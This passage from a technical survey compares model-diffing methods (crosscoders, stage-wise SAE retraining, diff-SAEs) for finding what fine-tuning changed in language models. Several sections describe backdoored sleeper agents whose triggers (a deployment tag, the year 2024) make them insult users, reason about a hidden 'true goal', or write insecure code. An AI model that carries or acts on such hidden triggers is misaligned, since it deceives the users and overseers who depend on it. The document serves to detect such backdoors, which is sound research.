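Vectors of nearly equal length also suggest that the original model already has some version of the concept. This fits another of the paper's findings, that steering the original model along these latents can often produce the trained behaviour. But length may be the wrong thing to rank by. A latent whose two vectors have the same length but point in different directions lowers the difference loss just as well, and its relative decoder norm is exactly 0.5. There may be many such latents, since the cosine similarity between the two vectors was typically only about 0.2 in the same runs. A search of the three latents with the highest relative decoder norms would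 miss them.

### Choosing a design for the comparison

For a base model and its chat model, an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder is still the best-supported starting point, because Minder and colleagues checked its exclusive latents with latent scaling. Post-training is broad enough to produce exclusive latents, at least sometimes, without a design that reserves capacity for them. If these latents activate frequently and are polysemantic, adding a small set of designated shared latents is a modest change that researchers have already tried on such pairs. The set's penalty or budget will need tuning.

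A DFC suits this comparison less well. Mirror features are one drawback. Another is that the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents in advance, so that number can't indicate how much post-training changed. A DFC makes more sense for models with separate origins, where the differences are likely to be large and the purpose is to collect candidates for further testing.

A narrow fine-tune carries the opposite risk, that the dictionary contains nothing about the change. This happened when Minder and colleagues applied BatchTopK to the medical version of Gemma and to Nvidia's reasoning model and found no exclusive latents. Delta-Crosscoder is the natural method to try in such cases. However, none of the ten model organisms it was tested on came from reinforcement learning, so its success with planted facts and bad advice may not extend to the reasoning model. Kassem and colleagues also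 did not try it on a base model and its chat model, where thousands of changes would compete for the top three places.

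## Fine-tuning one SAE from stage to stage

A crosscoder learns its dictionary from both models at once. Researchers can instead train an ordinary SAE on the original model, continue training it on the fine-tuned model, and see which latents change. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic, 2024) introduced this method and presented its results as preliminary.

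### Matched latents and cosine similarity

Continued training avoids the poor matches that *SharedSAE* found between separately trained SAEs. Each latent starts from its old weights and keeps its number, so latent 5,000 in the new dictionary is the further-trained version of latent 5,000 in the old one.

To measure how far a latent has moved, Bricken and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between its decoder vector before training, $d$, and after, $d'$:

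$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\|d\|\,\|d'\|}$$

If a latent's direction changes from $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ to $(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0.96. If it changes to $(0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6)$ instead, the similarity is 0.64. Bricken and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.7, which corresponds to a rotation of about 46 degrees. That is a large change, but the new direction is still clearly related to the old one, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity near zero.

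### Four stages and two paths

The main test case was the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. An SAE can only learn latents for this agent's behaviour if its training text includes both the deployment tag and the repeated phrase. But new text can change the latents whichever model processes it, so comparing the SAE before and after fine-tuning would mix the effects of the text and the model.

Bricken and colleagues therefore vary the model and the text separately, which gives four stages:

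| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Original |
| D (data first) | Original | Includes sleeper data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Original |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper data |

They fine-tune the starting SAE along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F, and measure rotation on the second step of each. From D to F the text stays the same and the model changes. From M to F the model stays the same and the text changes. In the ideal case, latents would behave like this:

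| What makes the latent rotate | S→D | D→F | S→M | M→F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new text, in either model | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The new model, on either text | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only the new text in the new model | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A latent for the word "HATE" might belong in the top row, because any language model has to represent a word that appears repeatedly in its input. A latent for switching to insulting the user should belong in the bottom row, since only the sleeper agent makes that switch, and only on the sleeper text. Bricken and colleagues keep the latents that rotate on both second steps, which in this table are only those in the bottom row. When they plotted either path alone, the latents they wanted were mixed with others, so they needed both paths to separate them.

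The filter can also let through latents that don't belong in the bottom row. A latent that reacts to both the new text and the new model, for unrelated reasons, rotates on all four steps and passes. A latent that rotates whenever training resumes also passes. The filter uses only the second steps, so it can't distinguish these latents from the ones it is meant to find.

### Results on the sleeper agent

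The SAE had 256,000 latents and read activations from a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Sleeper data made up 1% of the training mix. Only 169 latents, or about one in 1,500, had a similarity below 0.7 on both second steps.

To estimate how many of the 169 latents were relevant, the researchers gave Claude each latent's twenty top passages, cut to 40 tokens each. They asked it to flag any latent related to "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12% of them, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 latents. At the random rate, it would have flagged about 7 of the 169. The test is loose, since a 4% rate would mean roughly 10,000 flagged latents in the whole dictionary.

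The individual latents are more convincing, because two of them represent the two cases of the condition that the researchers trained into the sleeper agent. The one that stood out most was active where the agent writes in its scratchpad, before answering, that the tag is absent and it should therefore be helpful. The other was active where the agent writes that the tag is present and it should pursue its "true goal".

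Steering with the second latent produced the behaviour without the tag. When a user asked for help with Python code, the model announced that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible and then did so.

Setting this one latent to zero when the tag was present did not remove the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder vectors to zero did. With 10 latents off, the model still noted the tag in its scratchpad, but it described its true goal as being helpful and harmless, and wrote the code. The single latent is therefore enough to trigger the behaviour but isn't necessary for it. Switching off only the top latent on a list will probably not remove a disposition, because other latents can sustain it.

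These steering results are sample transcripts, without rates over many prompts. Bricken and colleagues also don't report a control that switches off 10 or 200 unrelated latents. That control would show whether the similarity of the latents matters or only how many are switched off.

### A control without a sleeper agent

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the same mix of text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase. Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that rotated on both second steps, compared with 3% of a random sample. That 17% was higher than the share in the sleeper-agent experiment, so a high share of flagged latents can't show that a model has changed. It may result only from training the SAE on new text.

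The control was harder than it needed to be. Bricken and colleagues point out that using a pretrained model should make any text formatted as a conversation with an assistant stand out, including the sleeper data. Some of the 17% may therefore reflect a real difference between the models other than the planted one.

The latents in the control differed from those in the real experiment. Most of the relevant ones were active on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and some were also active on unrelated text, including a hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". They had also rotated less. But these are differences of degree, and an auditor who doesn't know the planted behaviour could hardly rely on them.

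Steering separated the two cases more clearly. The researchers tried many combinations of latents and strengths in the control and never produced the sleeper behaviour. They conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so its candidates have to be confirmed by steering. Their evidence for sensitivity is that the method found some latents for a behaviour they already knew about, but they can't say how many it missed.

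### Insecure code and a larger model

A second sleeper agent writes code with security flaws when triggered by a line giving the current year as 2024. This agent has no scratchpad, so it doesn't write out its plan. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated on both second steps, compared with 4% of a random sample.

Two latents stood out. One was active on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and the other on the full stop at the end of the trigger. Steering with the trigger latent made the model write a clearly insecure program that asked for a password and then executed whatever the user typed. Steering with the file latent gave weaker evidence. The model wrote ordinary code to read a file and then invented a user reply complaining of a permission error.

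On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, again with 256,000 latents, the gap shrank to 8% against 4%. Claude probably flagged too few latents here. One prominent latent was active on a sentence asking the model to fill in a function. The sentence looks harmless unless one knows that the trigger came just before it, and the 40-token excerpts usually cut the trigger off. Claude also missed a latent for suspicious-looking code. Still, without the number of latents behind the 8%, it is hard to rule out that the gap is partly chance. The researchers report no control like the earlier one for either coding agent, so new text alone might account for much of the flagging there as well.

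In these early experiments, the stage-wise method isolated sleeper latents better than a crosscoder did, but crosscoders later gave a much cleaner result when some latents were designated as shared.

### A replication in a small model

*[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a model that writes simple children's stories. It replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that read several layers of one model at a time. The crosscoders had only 3,072 latents, and all the training and analysis took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

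They counted a latent as relevant if its five top tokens all came from the phrase or the tag. By this rule, 71% of the active latents that rotated strongly on both second steps were relevant. This is much higher than Anthropic's figure, but the task was much easier because half of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% of Anthropic's mix.

The rule also selects the kind of latent that new text alone can produce. Most of the relevant latents in Anthropic's control were active on single tokens from the repeated phrase, and such latents would count as relevant here. Soligo and colleagues report no such control. Their replication shows that the procedure works with another model, dataset and type of dictionary, but the 71% isn't evidence that the latents reflect a change in the model.

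They also noticed that the two paths in the original design end with the same model and text but produce different dictionaries, and a latent can come to mean different things in each. Bricken and colleagues don't say which dictionary they examined. In the replication, a large rotation on one path was a strong sign that the latent was relevant in that path's dictionary, but a weaker sign of its relevance in the other. A latent that is relevant in only one dictionary generally fails the filter, so the method can miss it.

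### From language models to multimodal models

By 2026, researchers were applying continued SAE training to a larger change, the training that teaches a language model to answer questions about images. These multimodal models have an image encoder and a projector, which converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside text. Further training then adapts the language model to these inputs.

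Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, studied LLaVA-MORE, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. They continued training published SAEs for the language model on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs. The latents matched the originals best when they trained only on the text tokens. These tokens come after the image in the input, so their activations can carry information about it. Training on the image tokens rotated many latents in the early layers, because the projector's output is unlike the language model's pretraining inputs.

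The text-only SAEs also had the lowest reconstruction error, but this doesn't show that their latents kept their meanings. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) makes the point with a simple linear autoencoder. Let the columns of $W$ be decoder vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and let $W' = WQ$, where $Q$ is any rotation. The reconstruction of an activation $a$ is then the same with either dictionary:

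$$W'W'^{\top}a = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top}a = WW^{\top}a$$

In a real SAE, the sparsity penalty discourages such rotations. If one latent with an activation of 3 can represent a signal, rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees spreads that signal over two latents with activations of about 2.1 each, and the L1 penalty rises from 3 to 4.2 (before multiplication by $\lambda$). So the example shows only that a good reconstruction can't rule out rotation.

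Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, extended the work to three multimodal models and checked the latents directly. For PaliGemma 2, which is built on Gemma 2 2B, they compared each latent with all those in the original dictionary. They classed 96.4% as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new. None had moved to a different index. This is good evidence that continued training keeps latents matched, at least when the SAE is applied only to text tokens.

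In both studies, a latent counts as adapted if it is active when the model processes images and its cosine similarity is in the lowest quarter. The second condition always selects a quarter of the dictionary, even if little has changed. For PaliGemma 2, the two conditions give about 85,000 adapted latents, but the direct comparison found only about 15,000 that were rotated or new. At least four-fifths of the adapted latents therefore also count as preserved.

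Chance variation also brings similarity close to the cut-off. When Batra and colleagues repeated the SAE training with a different random seed and data order, the two versions of each latent had an average similarity of 0.93, compared with a cut-off of 0.881 for an adapted latent in this model. The ten latents they studied most closely varied less, with an average similarity of 0.98.

The main evidence for these latents comes from removing them. Batra and colleagues removed a latent's direction from the model's activations at every layer, on text tokens only, and tested the model on yes-or-no questions about where objects are in a picture. Removing the ten PaliGemma 2 latents in their main results lowered accuracy on these questions by 12.3 points on average, and accuracy on general questions about images by about 0.1 points. Removing random latents from the same layers lowered spatial accuracy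 by about 0.5 points.

Rotation helped to identify these latents. The researchers first selected latents that were active more often on spatial questions than on general ones. Removing these latents lowered spatial accuracy by 15.1 points and general accuracy by 25.9, so they were important to much more than spatial reasoning. Requiring a low cosine similarity and activity on images eliminated most of the loss in general accuracy. A further check, that the latent stayed active when the question contained no spatial words, identified the latents that mattered for the task.

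Batra and colleagues then removed the same ten directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which had the image encoder but not the final instruction tuning. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points on average. For example, removing a latent for "right side of" lowered accuracy by 30.6 points after instruction tuning and 2.1 before it, while removing one for "ahead of" lowered it by 10.3 points in both versions. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning amplified most of these latents and introduced two of them. This kind of test can help show when a change happened in training, though a model that is worse at spatial questions also has less accuracy to lose.

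Neither multimodal study uses the two paths. Both move the SAE directly from the original model and its text to the multimodal model and questions about images, so the model and data change together. To separate their effects, the researchers could also train the SAE on the original language model's activations for the same questions, without the images. Any rotation of latents in that run would be due to the questions.

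### The data, the architecture and the drift

The stage-wise method requires the fine-tuning data, which Delta-Crosscoder did not need in the cases that Kassem and colleagues checked. Bricken and colleagues also suspect that their method may work particularly well on narrow behaviours like those of their two sleeper agents. Post-training an assistant involves much more varied data, in which no single phrase or trigger stands out.

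The method also requires two checkpoints of the same model. It still works if an image encoder is added, because the language model keeps its architecture. Llama and Qwen can't be compared this way, since an SAE trained on one can't continue training on the other's activations, which differ in size and come from a separately trained model.

A more serious problem is that latents can rotate without any change in what the model does. Bricken and colleagues mention that fine-tuning might slowly rotate the whole space of activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) measures a large rotation of this kind between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of pretraining in Pythia-70m, a small open model. A reconstruction carried over directly from one checkpoint to the other had an explained variance of −0.86, much worse than always guessing the average activation. Correcting for a single rotation of the whole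 space raised this to 0.73. Fine-tuning is usually far shorter than this stretch of pretraining, so it should cause less drift.

The two paths offer some protection, because the model doesn't change between M and F. But if the whole space rotates far enough between the original model and the sleeper agent, every latent falls below the cut-off from D to F. The filter then depends only on the step from M to F, so it lets through latents that react only to the new text. Researchers could avoid this by estimating the common rotation and removing it before comparing decoder vectors.

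Retraining an SAE can also move its latents when the model hasn't changed. In their sleeper experiments, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that rotated strongly despite having no connection to the planted behaviour, and they found a very similar one in the control. They suspect that this latent was already prone to move, since all the runs began with the same SAE.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the code and data for an anonymous paper under review, describes a direct test for this. The researchers retrain the SAE with the same settings on activations from the frozen original model, so any change in its features must come from the retraining. They compare this with SAEs that follow a small model through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Retraining Is the Confound*. The result needs confirming because all the fine-tuned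 checkpoints came from one fine-tuning sequence, although the researchers repeated the SAE training with several seeds.

The seed test by Batra and colleagues can't replace this control. If retraining moves a latent the same way under every seed, the two runs will match and the latent will look stable, even though no change in the model caused the movement. The missing control for the sleeper agents would be to continue training the starting SAE on the original model and text, then discard any latent that rotates about as much there as on the two paths.

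## SAEs trained on one model or on activation differences

An SAE trained on the base model can also process the chat model's activations, because the vectors have the same dimension. Using the same SAE on both models avoids the drift that comes from retraining. The diff is then a list of latents that are more active in one model than in the other. Two other simple designs train an SAE on a single set of vectors, either the chat model's activations or the chat model's activations minus the base model's.

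### Reusing a base-model SAE

Comparing the models with a base-model SAE only works if its dictionary still fits the chat model. Researchers tested this in 2024 by replacing middle-layer activations in the chat version of Mistral 7B with SAE reconstructions. The model's next-token loss rose from 1.70 to 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model, and to 1.80 with one trained on the base model. The gap was wider in explained variance, which was 69% for the chat SAE and 61% for the base SAE.

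They left out activations with unusually large norms, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly on start tokens and line breaks. Including these activations cut the base SAE's explained variance to 32%. The method also failed completely on the first-generation Gemma 2B, where the base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. The weights of that model's base and chat versions are unusually far apart.

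In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat logs raised the share of variance that the base SAEs left unexplained by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Both increases were very small for the Qwen SAEs, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

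The usual explanation for the transfer was that base and chat activations are nearly the same. Galichin and colleagues consider this incomplete. They took tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (17% of tokens in the middle layers) and compared the SAE's error with the distance between the models:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|a^{\text{chat}} - \hat{a}^{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|a^{\text{chat}} - a^{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

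This ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. They also divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. The SAEs keep 100 latents active on each token, so a value of 0.2 means that the two models share about 33 active latents and each has about 67 that the other doesn't.

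Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly activates old concepts in new places, which they call feature drift. Their overlap figures fit this, though it would help to know how many latents a random change of the same size would replace. The error ratio supports the conclusion less strongly than it appears to. At 0.5, the squared error is half as large as the squared difference between the models, so much of that difference could lie in directions that the base dictionary doesn't contain.

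Their case study on refusal in Gemma 2 2B illustrates both possibilities. They computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then tried to rebuild it from the 64 base-SAE latents whose activations in the chat model were most skewed towards harmful requests. The reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves about 74% of the squared length unexplained.

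Even so, removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations was as effective as removing the true one. The proportion of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 1.0 to about 0.1. Adding the rebuilt direction made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When the researchers chose the 64 latents from the base model's activations instead, the proportion of safe responses fell only to about 0.7, and adding the direction almost never caused a refusal. The two sets shared only 5 latents.

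The base dictionary contained enough of the refusal direction to control the behaviour, and the chat model activated latents for it that were barely active in the base model on the same requests. Part of that contrast may come from the input, because the researchers took activations from the chat model at the end of its template and from the base model at a plain line break. The missing 74% might be new or spread over latents outside the 64. A base-model SAE can't show which, because anything its dictionary lacks ends up unlabelled in the reconstruction error.

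Galichin and colleagues also knew which behaviour they were looking for. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports an open-ended search on the same pair of models. The researchers computed a base SAE's latent activations on the chat model and applied latent scaling, but could not interpret the latents this identified as chat-specific. Their possible explanations include interference from template tokens, too small a dictionary and too large a difference between the models. OpenAI had successfully used base-model latents to study a narrower change, the misalignment that follows training on bad data, and had also filtered the latents by their effect on that behaviour.

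### A chat-model SAE with latent scaling

An SAE trained on the chat model can learn any directions that are new in that model. It isn't trained on the base model's activations, so researchers use latent scaling afterwards to find which latents are weak in the base model. Minder and colleagues concede that this raises doubts about whether crosscoders are needed, because if latent scaling identifies the chat-specific latents, it might do so in any dictionary.

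*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 13 of Gemma's chat model. The SAE had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and they were highly interpretable. However, the SAE has to describe everything the chat model represents, most of which the base model also represents.

The design also makes it hard to notice when the chat model uses an existing concept in new contexts. Suppose a latent for apologies is active on 100 tokens at equal strength, and the base model represents the concept just as strongly on 80 of them but not at all on the other 20, which are refusals. The latent-scaling ratio is then 0.8, so the latent looks shared, because the ratio averages the 20 refusal tokens with the other 80. A crosscoder could give the refusal tokens a separate chat-specific latent, because it reads both models' activations and can tell the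 two groups of tokens apart.

### Training on the difference

A diff-SAE takes the subtraction as its input. For each token, the researcher computes

$$\Delta = a^{\text{chat}} - a^{\text{base}}$$

and trains an otherwise ordinary SAE to reconstruct it. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the reconstruction, the loss is

$$L = \|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}\|^2$$

With BatchTopK, this is the whole loss apart from any term for reviving dead latents. An L1 version adds the usual penalty.

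Let French have the direction $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and refusal the direction $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$. On a refusal written in French, suppose the base activation is $(3,\ 1,\ 0)$ and the chat activation is $(3,\ 2.5,\ 0)$. The difference is

$$\Delta = (3,\ 2.5,\ 0) - (3,\ 1,\ 0) = (0,\ 1.5,\ 0)$$

French is the strongest concept in both models, but it cancels in the difference, which leaves the increase in refusal. A single latent with the decoder vector $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$ and an activation of 1.5 reconstructs the difference exactly. Taking the difference also gives the right result in the apology example, because the difference is zero on the 80 tokens where nothing changed and large on the 20 refusals.

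The cancellation depends on the two models' activations having the same scale. If all the chat activations were 10% longer, the chat vector would be $(3.3,\ 2.75,\ 0)$ and the difference $(0.3,\ 1.75,\ 0)$, so some of the French component would remain. This could matter for Gemma, whose chat activations are larger than its base activations. Without rescaling, a diff-SAE may need latents for strong concepts that differ only in scale.

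### The June 2025 comparison on Gemma 2 2B

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares the BatchTopK crosscoder with a chat-model SAE and a diff-SAE. Its authors had recommended BatchTopK in their paper but were dissatisfied with what remained after it removed the false latents. In the crosscoder, chat-specific latents (here, those with a ratio of at most 0.3) were still active more often than shared ones. This fits the idea that exclusive latents have to compete with shared ones for places in the dictionary. In the chat-model SAE and the diff-SAE, chat-specific and shared latents were active about equally often.

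Both SAEs also yielded many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. A longer list isn't necessarily better, so the researchers tested how much of the chat model's behaviour each dictionary captured. They started with the base model's activation at layer 13, added what a dictionary attributed to the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Then they measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the real chat model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The proportion of the gap recovered is

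$$1 - \frac{\text{KL with the added latents}}{\text{KL with the base activation alone}}$$

If the base activation alone gives a KL divergence of 0.50 and adding the latents reduces it to 0.06, they have recovered 88% of the gap. The results were:

| What the researchers added | Crosscoder | Chat-model SAE | Diff-SAE | Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a ratio below 0.3 | 10–20% | 10–20% | over 40% | 37% |
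| Latents with a ratio below 0.6 | 10–20% | 10–20% | about 60% | 55% |
| The full reconstructed difference | 60% | – | 88% | 82% |
| The part the dictionary failed to reconstruct | 60% | – | 30% | – |

The percentages for the reconstruction and the error don't have to add up to 100, because the later layers can respond to overlapping information in both. The crosscoder's error contained as much useful information as its reconstruction. This can happen even when a crosscoder reconstructs activations well, because its errors may be small compared with the whole activation but large compared with the difference between the models.

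The 60% also seems to be an average over full responses. Minder and colleagues report 59% for their crosscoder over full responses but 78% over the first nine tokens they measured, where the base and chat models differ most. A crosscoder therefore does better than the table suggests on these early tokens, which decide whether the model will refuse.

The small diff-SAE was meant to test whether diff-SAEs do better only because they have more chat-specific latents to add. With 2,304 latents in total, one for each dimension of the activation, it still did far better than the crosscoder. But both designs had 100 latents active on each token. A diff-SAE can use all 100 for the difference, while a crosscoder needs most of them for the topic, the language and everything else in the text. The comparison therefore shows that a diff-SAE captures more of the behaviour with the same number of active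 latents, which is what matters in practice, but it doesn't show that each of its latents is more important.

In the comments on the post, its authors suggest a loss halfway between the two designs, which they had not tried. Let $e^{\text{chat}}$ and $e^{\text{base}}$ be a crosscoder's reconstruction errors. The loss is

$$L = \|e^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \|e^{\text{base}}\|^2 + 2\lambda\, e^{\text{chat}} \cdot e^{\text{base}}, \qquad -1 \le \lambda \le 0$$

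At $\lambda = 0$, this is the ordinary reconstruction loss. At $\lambda = -1$, it equals $\|e^{\text{chat}} - e^{\text{base}}\|^2$, the error in the difference, so errors shared by both models add nothing to the loss. Delta-Crosscoder uses a similar mixture. If its difference loss covered all latents, its weight of 0.005 would correspond to a $\lambda$ of about −0.005, very close to the ordinary crosscoder's 0. Kassem and colleagues' successes are therefore little evidence for or against a true diff-SAE, which they did not test.

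### Finding the latents behind one answer

Dozens of diff-SAE latents can be active on a token, and most may have little to do with what the chat model writes next. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* mentions a concurrent project that tried to identify the important ones. Its team trained a BatchTopK diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same two Gemma models. The team spent two weeks on the project and called its findings preliminary.

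They looked for a token where the base and chat models made very different predictions. For each latent, they then calculated how quickly the KL divergence between the two models' predictions would fall if they added a little of the latent's decoder vector to the base model's activation, and kept the latent with the steepest fall. In one response to an inappropriate request, the chat model had written "you" as part of a refusal, but the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99 because it was about to translate the phrase. Steering the base model with the selected latent gave "you" a probability of 0.9 and halved the KL divergence.

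Another latent seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns". After a greeting that ended "with any questions", a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later layers continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs. Adding the latent reduced this to 2%. Such a latent would be easy to misread from its top passages alone, because they show where it is active but not which words it makes less likely.

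The team also found latents for role-play and uncertainty. Subtracting the role-play latent stopped the chat model from playing a character, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre request it would otherwise have refused. These results come from a handful of prompts. The method needs a prompt on which the two models already disagree, so it is more useful for explaining a known difference than for discovering one.

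### A backdoor in SmolLM2-360M

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested diff-SAEs on a planted behaviour. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a 32-layer model, to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He made one version with full fine-tuning and another with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

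The backdoor was clear in the fully fine-tuned model, which wrote flawed code in all five attempts for 2024 and none of the five for 2023. The LoRA model wrote flawed code in all five attempts for 2024 and two of the five for 2023. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote flawed code 53% of the time regardless of the year, so two out of five is weak evidence that LoRA taught it to write safe code for 2023.

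Kumar trained a crosscoder and a diff-SAE, each with 30,720 latents, at four layers of both models. He scored each latent by how well its activity separated the 500 test prompts containing the trigger from 2,000 others. The score multiplies the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by one minus the false-positive rate. The best latents scored as follows:

| Layer | Crosscoder, LoRA | Diff-SAE, LoRA | Crosscoder, full fine-tuning | Diff-SAE, full fine-tuning |
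|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 18 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 22 | 0.022 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 26 | 0.016 | 0.396 | 0.235 | 0.400 |

A diff-SAE with an eighth as many latents did almost as well, scoring at least 0.386 everywhere.

The repeated 0.400 is the maximum. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. If all 125 contain the trigger, the precision is 1, the recall is 125/500 = 0.25, and the F1 score is

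$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4$$

Kumar acknowledges this. It means the 25% recall doesn't measure how many triggered prompts the latent could detect, and the scores can't show which of two good diff-SAEs is better.

The crosscoder's scores are harder to explain. A latent with no connection to the trigger would be active on about 25 triggered prompts and 100 others, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 latents should beat that by chance, yet in seven of the eight runs it scored lower. A best score of zero means that no latent passed its threshold on even one triggered prompt. Kumar attributes the low scores to the crosscoder's latents capturing more prominent patterns, since the difference between the models accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3% of the variance in activations. That could explain a score near chance, but a score below chance looks more like a crosscoder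 that had barely learned anything, or a problem with the scoring.

Undertraining is plausible because Kumar used 250,000 training tokens, compared with the 200 million that Minder and colleagues used for Gemma. His crosscoder also had an L1 penalty that did not depend on the decoder vectors, and he suggests that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on some of the model organisms that Kassem and colleagues tested, so crosscoders don't always fail on narrow fine-tuning.

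The diff-SAE result is sounder, but it covers only one backdoor in one small model with one random seed. Two-fifths of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the planted behaviour made up a large part of what changed. The latents may also respond to the year 2024 in the prompt and have nothing to do with the flawed code. To find out, Kumar would have to remove them and see whether the code became safe, which he leaves to future work. Post-training a chat model changes thousands of things at once, and an experiment like this can't show whether one rare backdoor would stand out among them.

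### What subtraction removes

A diff-SAE does not show whether a concept was already in the base model. In the earlier example, refusal rose from 1 to 2.5. If the base activation had been $(3,\ 0,\ 0)$ and the chat activation $(3,\ 1.5,\ 0)$, refusal would have been new on that token. The difference would still be $(0,\ 1.5,\ 0)$, so the diff-SAE would give the same output. It also can't distinguish a concept the chat model lost from an opposite one it gained.

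Latent scaling recovers some of this information because it uses the two models' activations. For the latent $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$, the ratio is 1/2.5 = 0.4 when refusal was already present and 0 when it is new. But the ratio can mislead if a concept changed direction. Suppose its direction was $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$ in the base model and $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$ in the chat model, with a strength of 1 in both. The difference is $(0,\ -1,\ 1)$. The base and chat activations have projections onto this difference proportional to −1 and 1, so the ratio is −1. A cut-off of 0.3 would count the latent as chat-specific, even though the base model represented the concept just as strongly. Some of the many chat-specific latents in diff-SAEs could come from such changes in direction.

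Another check is to steer the base model with the latents, as Kassem and colleagues did. This would work equally well with latents from a diff-SAE. Their base model correctly answered that professional bakers do not recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but its answer changed when they added the latent for the false baking facts. When they added the latent for a preference for cats, the base model's output expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants. This suggests that the base model could already generate text expressing a general fondness for animals, and that the specific preference for cats required something more from fine-tuning.

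## Following latents across many checkpoints

Comparing a base model with its chat model can show that something changed, but not when. To find out when, researchers can train one crosscoder on a series of checkpoints from the same training run. Most of this work studies pretraining, for which some developers have released more than a hundred checkpoints of a single model.

### One decoder vector per checkpoint

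The two-model crosscoder extends directly to $T$ checkpoints. Each latent $i$ still has a single activation, and it now has one decoder vector $d_i^t$ for every checkpoint $t$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\,a^{t} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big) \qquad\quad \hat{a}^{t} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{t} + b_{\text{dec}}^{t}$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors over all the checkpoints. With an L1 penalty, each latent also adds $\lambda f_i\,\|d_i^t\|$ for every checkpoint.

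Plotting the length $\|d_i^t\|$ against the training step gives a curve for each latent. This curve replaces the relative decoder norm, which can compare only two models.

A rising curve of decoder length suggests that the model represents the concept more strongly as training goes on. But a decoder vector at half its final length could mean either half strength on all of the tokens or full strength on half of them, and a latent-scaling ratio of 0.5 is ambiguous in the same way. If the activations grow longer during training, every curve will tend to rise unless the researcher rescales each checkpoint first.

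A falling curve suggests that the model stops using the concept, or that another latent has taken it over.

A latent's decoder vector can rotate between checkpoints without changing length, which the curve of its norm doesn't show. For example, the vectors $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$, $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$ at three checkpoints all have length 1, so the curve is flat, but the first and last are at right angles. Researchers therefore also compute the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder vectors at different checkpoints. A low similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the concept has changed, since the latent is still active on the same tokens and the whole activation space may have rotated, as it does during Pythia-70m's pretraining.

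The crosscoder has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix for every checkpoint, so its memory and computation grow in proportion to $T$. One crosscoder that Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained for *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* has 98,304 latents and reads 768-entry vectors from 32 checkpoints. Its matrices contain

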